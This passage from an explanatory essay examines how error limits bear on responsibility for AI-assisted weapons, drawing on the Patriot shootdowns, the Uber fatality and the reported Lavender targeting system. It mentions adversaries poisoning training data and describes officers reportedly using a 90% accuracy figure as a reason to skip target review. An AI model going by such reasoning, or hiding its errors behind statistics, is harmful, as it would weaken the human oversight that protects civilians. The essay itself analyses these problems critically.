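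However, commanders may struggle to use the information. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite the former war-crimes prosecutor Dan Saxon, who lists what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon. The list includes the weapon's accuracy, the presence of civilians, possible enemy tampering, the crew's training and whether staff could switch the weapon off immediately. A table of error limits with confidence levels adds to this burden unless someone explains what it means for the mission.

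An attack can still be wrong when both conditions are met. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war may fully control it, and is culpable because of that control.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn can leave nobody to blame. People are normally responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control what it does. If a machine keeps changing its own rules as it operates, neither its maker nor its user can predict and control it. Matthias called this a responsibility gap.

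Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in 2007. In his view, a just war requires that someone can fairly answer for each death. Programmers can't fairly answer for choices the machine learned to make by itself, particularly if they warned buyers that this could happen. Commanders don't control those choices either, and punishing a machine makes no sense.

Error limits partly answer this. The aircraft network's weights stay fixed during use, so its developers can predict roughly how many tracks it will get wrong, though not which ones. That is enough to hold someone responsible for approving it. Similarly, a health regulator can't foresee which patients will react badly to a medicine, but still has to justify letting doctors prescribe it.

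The reply fails for a weapon that learns in the field, because its error limit stops applying each time its weights change. Boulanin told the House of Lords AI in Weapons Systems Committee that such a weapon would need a new legal review to check that the learning had not made its effects indiscriminate. He thought it more likely that armed forces would collect what a system learned on a mission, retest the system, and only then use it again.

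### What a percentage leaves undecided

A low average error rate doesn't justify shooting at a particular aircraft. If hostile aircraft are rare, most "military" labels may be false despite the low rate. The commander can cite the error limit to defend relying on the network in general, but defending an attack requires evidence about the aircraft attacked, such as its response to a radio call.

The limit also depends on a moral choice about how much risk is acceptable. An engineer can calculate that a limit of 0.2% allows 200 wrong labels on 100,000 tracks, but not whether defending the base is worth that risk to airline passengers, who had no say in the choice. The people who run an air-defence system accept some risk of error even if nobody calculates it. If the limit is stated, others can at least identify who chose it and ask why.

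People also make less visible choices, such as how to label data. Yusef told the House of Lords AI in Weapons Systems Committee that two systems with "80% accuracy" may not be equally accurate if different people labelled their data. A regulator who compared the two figures without checking the labels could approve the worse system.

A system can also cause harm without doing anything its developers would count as an error. At the same hearing, the software engineer Laura Nolan retold a story from Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT. Two navy pilots were on a training exercise, and one of them fired what should have been a dummy missile. The aircraft automatically detected that the chosen firing tube was obstructed and switched to another, which held a live missile. The switching system worked as its designers intended, so this would have counted as a success in tests of its error rate.

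Nolan concluded that draft international guidelines are too demanding when they require commanders to anticipate the effects of an attack whose exact time, place and target a machine will choose. The possible outcomes multiply quickly as people and machines interact. Restricting the time and area of an attack reduces this problem, but a limit on labelling errors alone doesn't.

### Who answers for what

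Boulanin stressed that weapons don't comply with the law; states and people do. Their responsibilities differ, and so does the help that an error limit gives an investigator:

| Who | What they have to justify | What the limit helps to show |
|---|---|---|
| State | Fielding the weapon and ensuring lawful use | Whether officials knew the risk |
| Commander | Using it at that time and place | Whether conditions matched the approved ones |
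| Developer | The design, the tests and the stated limit | Whether the network did worse than promised |
| Operator | Accepting or rejecting one label | Very little, because the limit describes many tracks |

A state can pay for a mistake even when no individual has committed a crime. Criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge and intention, which an honest misidentification lacks. In 1996, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed when the USS Vincennes shot down their airliner, but it did not admit legal liability. A US appeals court had earlier rejected a lawsuit against the government and the companies that built the ship's air-defence system.

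An accurate error limit can protect a developer. Under a 1988 Supreme Court decision, American military contractors can usually avoid liability for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about. This rewards candor but also shifts responsibility to the government. This shift is fair only if officials can understand the limit and are free to reject the system.

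Responsibility can then fall on the operator. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a highly automated system, the nearest person may take the blame despite having had little control, and this protects the technology and its makers.

In 2018, an Uber test car in automated mode killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Arizona. Federal investigators found that the software never correctly classified her as a pedestrian, that Uber's safety practices were inadequate, and that the safety driver had been looking at a phone. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The people who relied on one bored driver to catch the software's mistakes were also at fault.

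Error limits could make this worse. The aircraft network's safety case assumes that operators correct at least half of its wrong labels, so an investigator might treat every missed error as the operator's failure. A better safety case would limit the combined errors of the network and operator, as measured in realistic trials. If trained operators missed 70% of the network's errors in those trials, a similar miss in combat would be unsurprising, and whoever approved the system would have to explain why that miss rate was acceptable.

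*The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (UK Government, 2024) describes accountability as a system that works through safety duty holders, the chain of command and the rules of engagement. It acknowledges that people other than those who deploy a weapon make some of the decisions that shape its behaviour. This spreads responsibility to people with more power than the operator, provided that someone records who made each decision.

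### An enemy who changes the conditions

An enemy can try to make any error limit out of date. Van Diggelen told the House of Lords AI in Weapons Systems Committee that enemies will camouflage their equipment in strange ways so that AI fails to recognise it. A commander could then truthfully say that nobody had foreseen the new error rate.

The old limit still helps because the commander can compare it with the errors the unit finds. Suppose the unit checks 50 of the network's labels on a rainy night and finds five errors. If the true error rate were still 1.8%, five or more errors would occur by chance only about once in 500 such checks. A commander who ignores that result can no longer claim not to have known about the problem. However, the unit has to learn the true identity of the aircraft soon enough to notice the errors, and the first raid may do the damage before then.

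Disclosure also creates a security risk. Calder told the committee that opening up a black-box system and summarising what it does gives an adversary information they can use to poison its data. She added that developers increasingly rely on ready-made components and open sources, which they can't fully control. An enemy who read even the aircraft network's short table of limits would know to attack at night or in rain.

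Governments can keep the figures secret and still let trusted outsiders examine them. The House of Lords committee insisted that ministers must not use secrecy to avoid accountability. The UK Government replied that it would share suitable information about classified programmes with Parliament. This allows some scrutiny, but the families of people killed abroad would have to trust reviewers from the country responsible for the deaths.

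Outsiders also have little physical evidence to examine. Van Diggelen pointed out that a chemical weapon leaves traces, but nothing at the scene shows that an enemy let a weapon operate fully autonomously. Ramchurn thinks records of data and decisions could help prove guilt for war crimes. The armed force under suspicion would usually own these records, so an independent body would need the power to obtain them.

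### The Patriot shootdowns

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. On 2 April another Patriot shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The Patriot's computer used rules written by programmers to classify aircraft and missiles, so the opacity of neural networks played no part in these accidents.

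According to the British Ministry of Defence's 2004 accident summary, the computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The crew asked for an electronic identification signal and got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. They had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence.

The British investigators found faults beyond the crew's own actions. The classification rules were too broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world instead of the threat from Iraq. The battery lacked the communications equipment to get a wider picture of the aircraft nearby. The crew's training had concentrated on generic threats rather than on recognising false alarms.

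A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reached similar conclusions in its 2005 summary. The Patriot operated largely automatically, and its crews had learned to trust its software. This arrangement was designed for heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq the Patriot faced nine enemy ballistic missiles and about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. The electronic identification system performed poorly, as it had in training exercises.

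An overall error limit might have reassured people before the war. Two shootdowns in 41,000 flights is about one in 20,000, although many of those flights never came near a Patriot. If planners had accepted a limit of one in 10,000, they would have accepted about four shootdowns in this campaign. They could have seen the danger by multiplying the rate by the expected number of flights.

A separate error limit for a battery that lacked full communications and had friendly aircraft around it would have been more useful, because it could have given commanders a reason to forbid such a battery to fire on a computer classification alone. But the exercises had already revealed the identification problem and nobody had fixed it, so a published limit would have changed little unless a named official also had a duty to act on it.

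### Lavender

A reported Israeli system called Lavender raises the opposite problem, because officers allegedly knew its error rate and accepted it. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, drew on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said the system scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. People above a chosen threshold became potential targets. At its peak, Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people.

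About two weeks into the war that began in October 2023, intelligence staff reportedly checked a random sample of several hundred marked people and found that 90% had been marked correctly. The army then allowed officers to adopt the lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, only to confirm that the target was a man.

In a statement to The Guardian, the IDF, Israel's armed forces, denied using AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack. It said that analysts must independently verify each target and that commanders must assess the expected civilian harm of each strike. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that outsiders can't fully test the reported claims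 without access to the IDF's systems. According to *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026), no one has independently audited the 10% error rate.

If the officers' account is accurate, the army used an error rate as a reason to check less. One officer defended this by saying a statistical mechanism was more trustworthy than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Another argued that a war leaves no time to investigate every junior militant. The comparison with human judgement is a serious argument, but it needs an error rate for human analysts, which the officers did not give.

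The reported 90% was also weaker evidence than it sounds:

- If the sample contained 300 people and 30 were wrong, the upper limit on the error rate at 95% confidence would be about 13%. That would be 4,900 of the 37,000, instead of 3,700.
- Officers said they lowered the threshold on days with too few targets, which brought in police and civil defence workers. A result from one threshold does not apply to a lower one.
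- Confirming that a target was a man could not reveal that he was the wrong man. One officer said that most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a militant had given his phone to a relative or someone else.
- The rate did not count bystanders. Two sources said that the army permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, so a strike could kill a whole family and still count as a correct identification.

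Publishing the figure would have allowed lawyers, legislators and allied governments to ask how the army measured it, which threshold it applied to and who had accepted it. Publication would not have made the strikes lawful. The army says its rules require it to examine each target individually, and an average can't replace that examination. Publication would also have required the army to acknowledge using such a system, which it denies.

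On the officers' account, there is no responsibility gap. People approved the lists, set the threshold and decided how many civilians a strike could kill, and officers authorised the attacks. They knew enough to answer for those decisions. Whether they ever have to depends on an authority that can access the records and impose consequences.

UN special rapporteurs condemned the reported use of AI in Gaza in April 2024, and the army published a further defence of its methods that June. TRT Haber's *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale* relays a +972 investigation into what followed. The report comes from Turkey's state broadcaster and is openly hostile to Israel. According to the investigation, by August 2026 the army had examined only about 150 cases out of tens of thousands of strikes, and no senior officer had stood trial. The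 investigation also found that when the army killed someone the software had flagged, it always recorded that person as a terrorist. If so, an error rate calculated from those records would be zero, however many of the dead were civilians.
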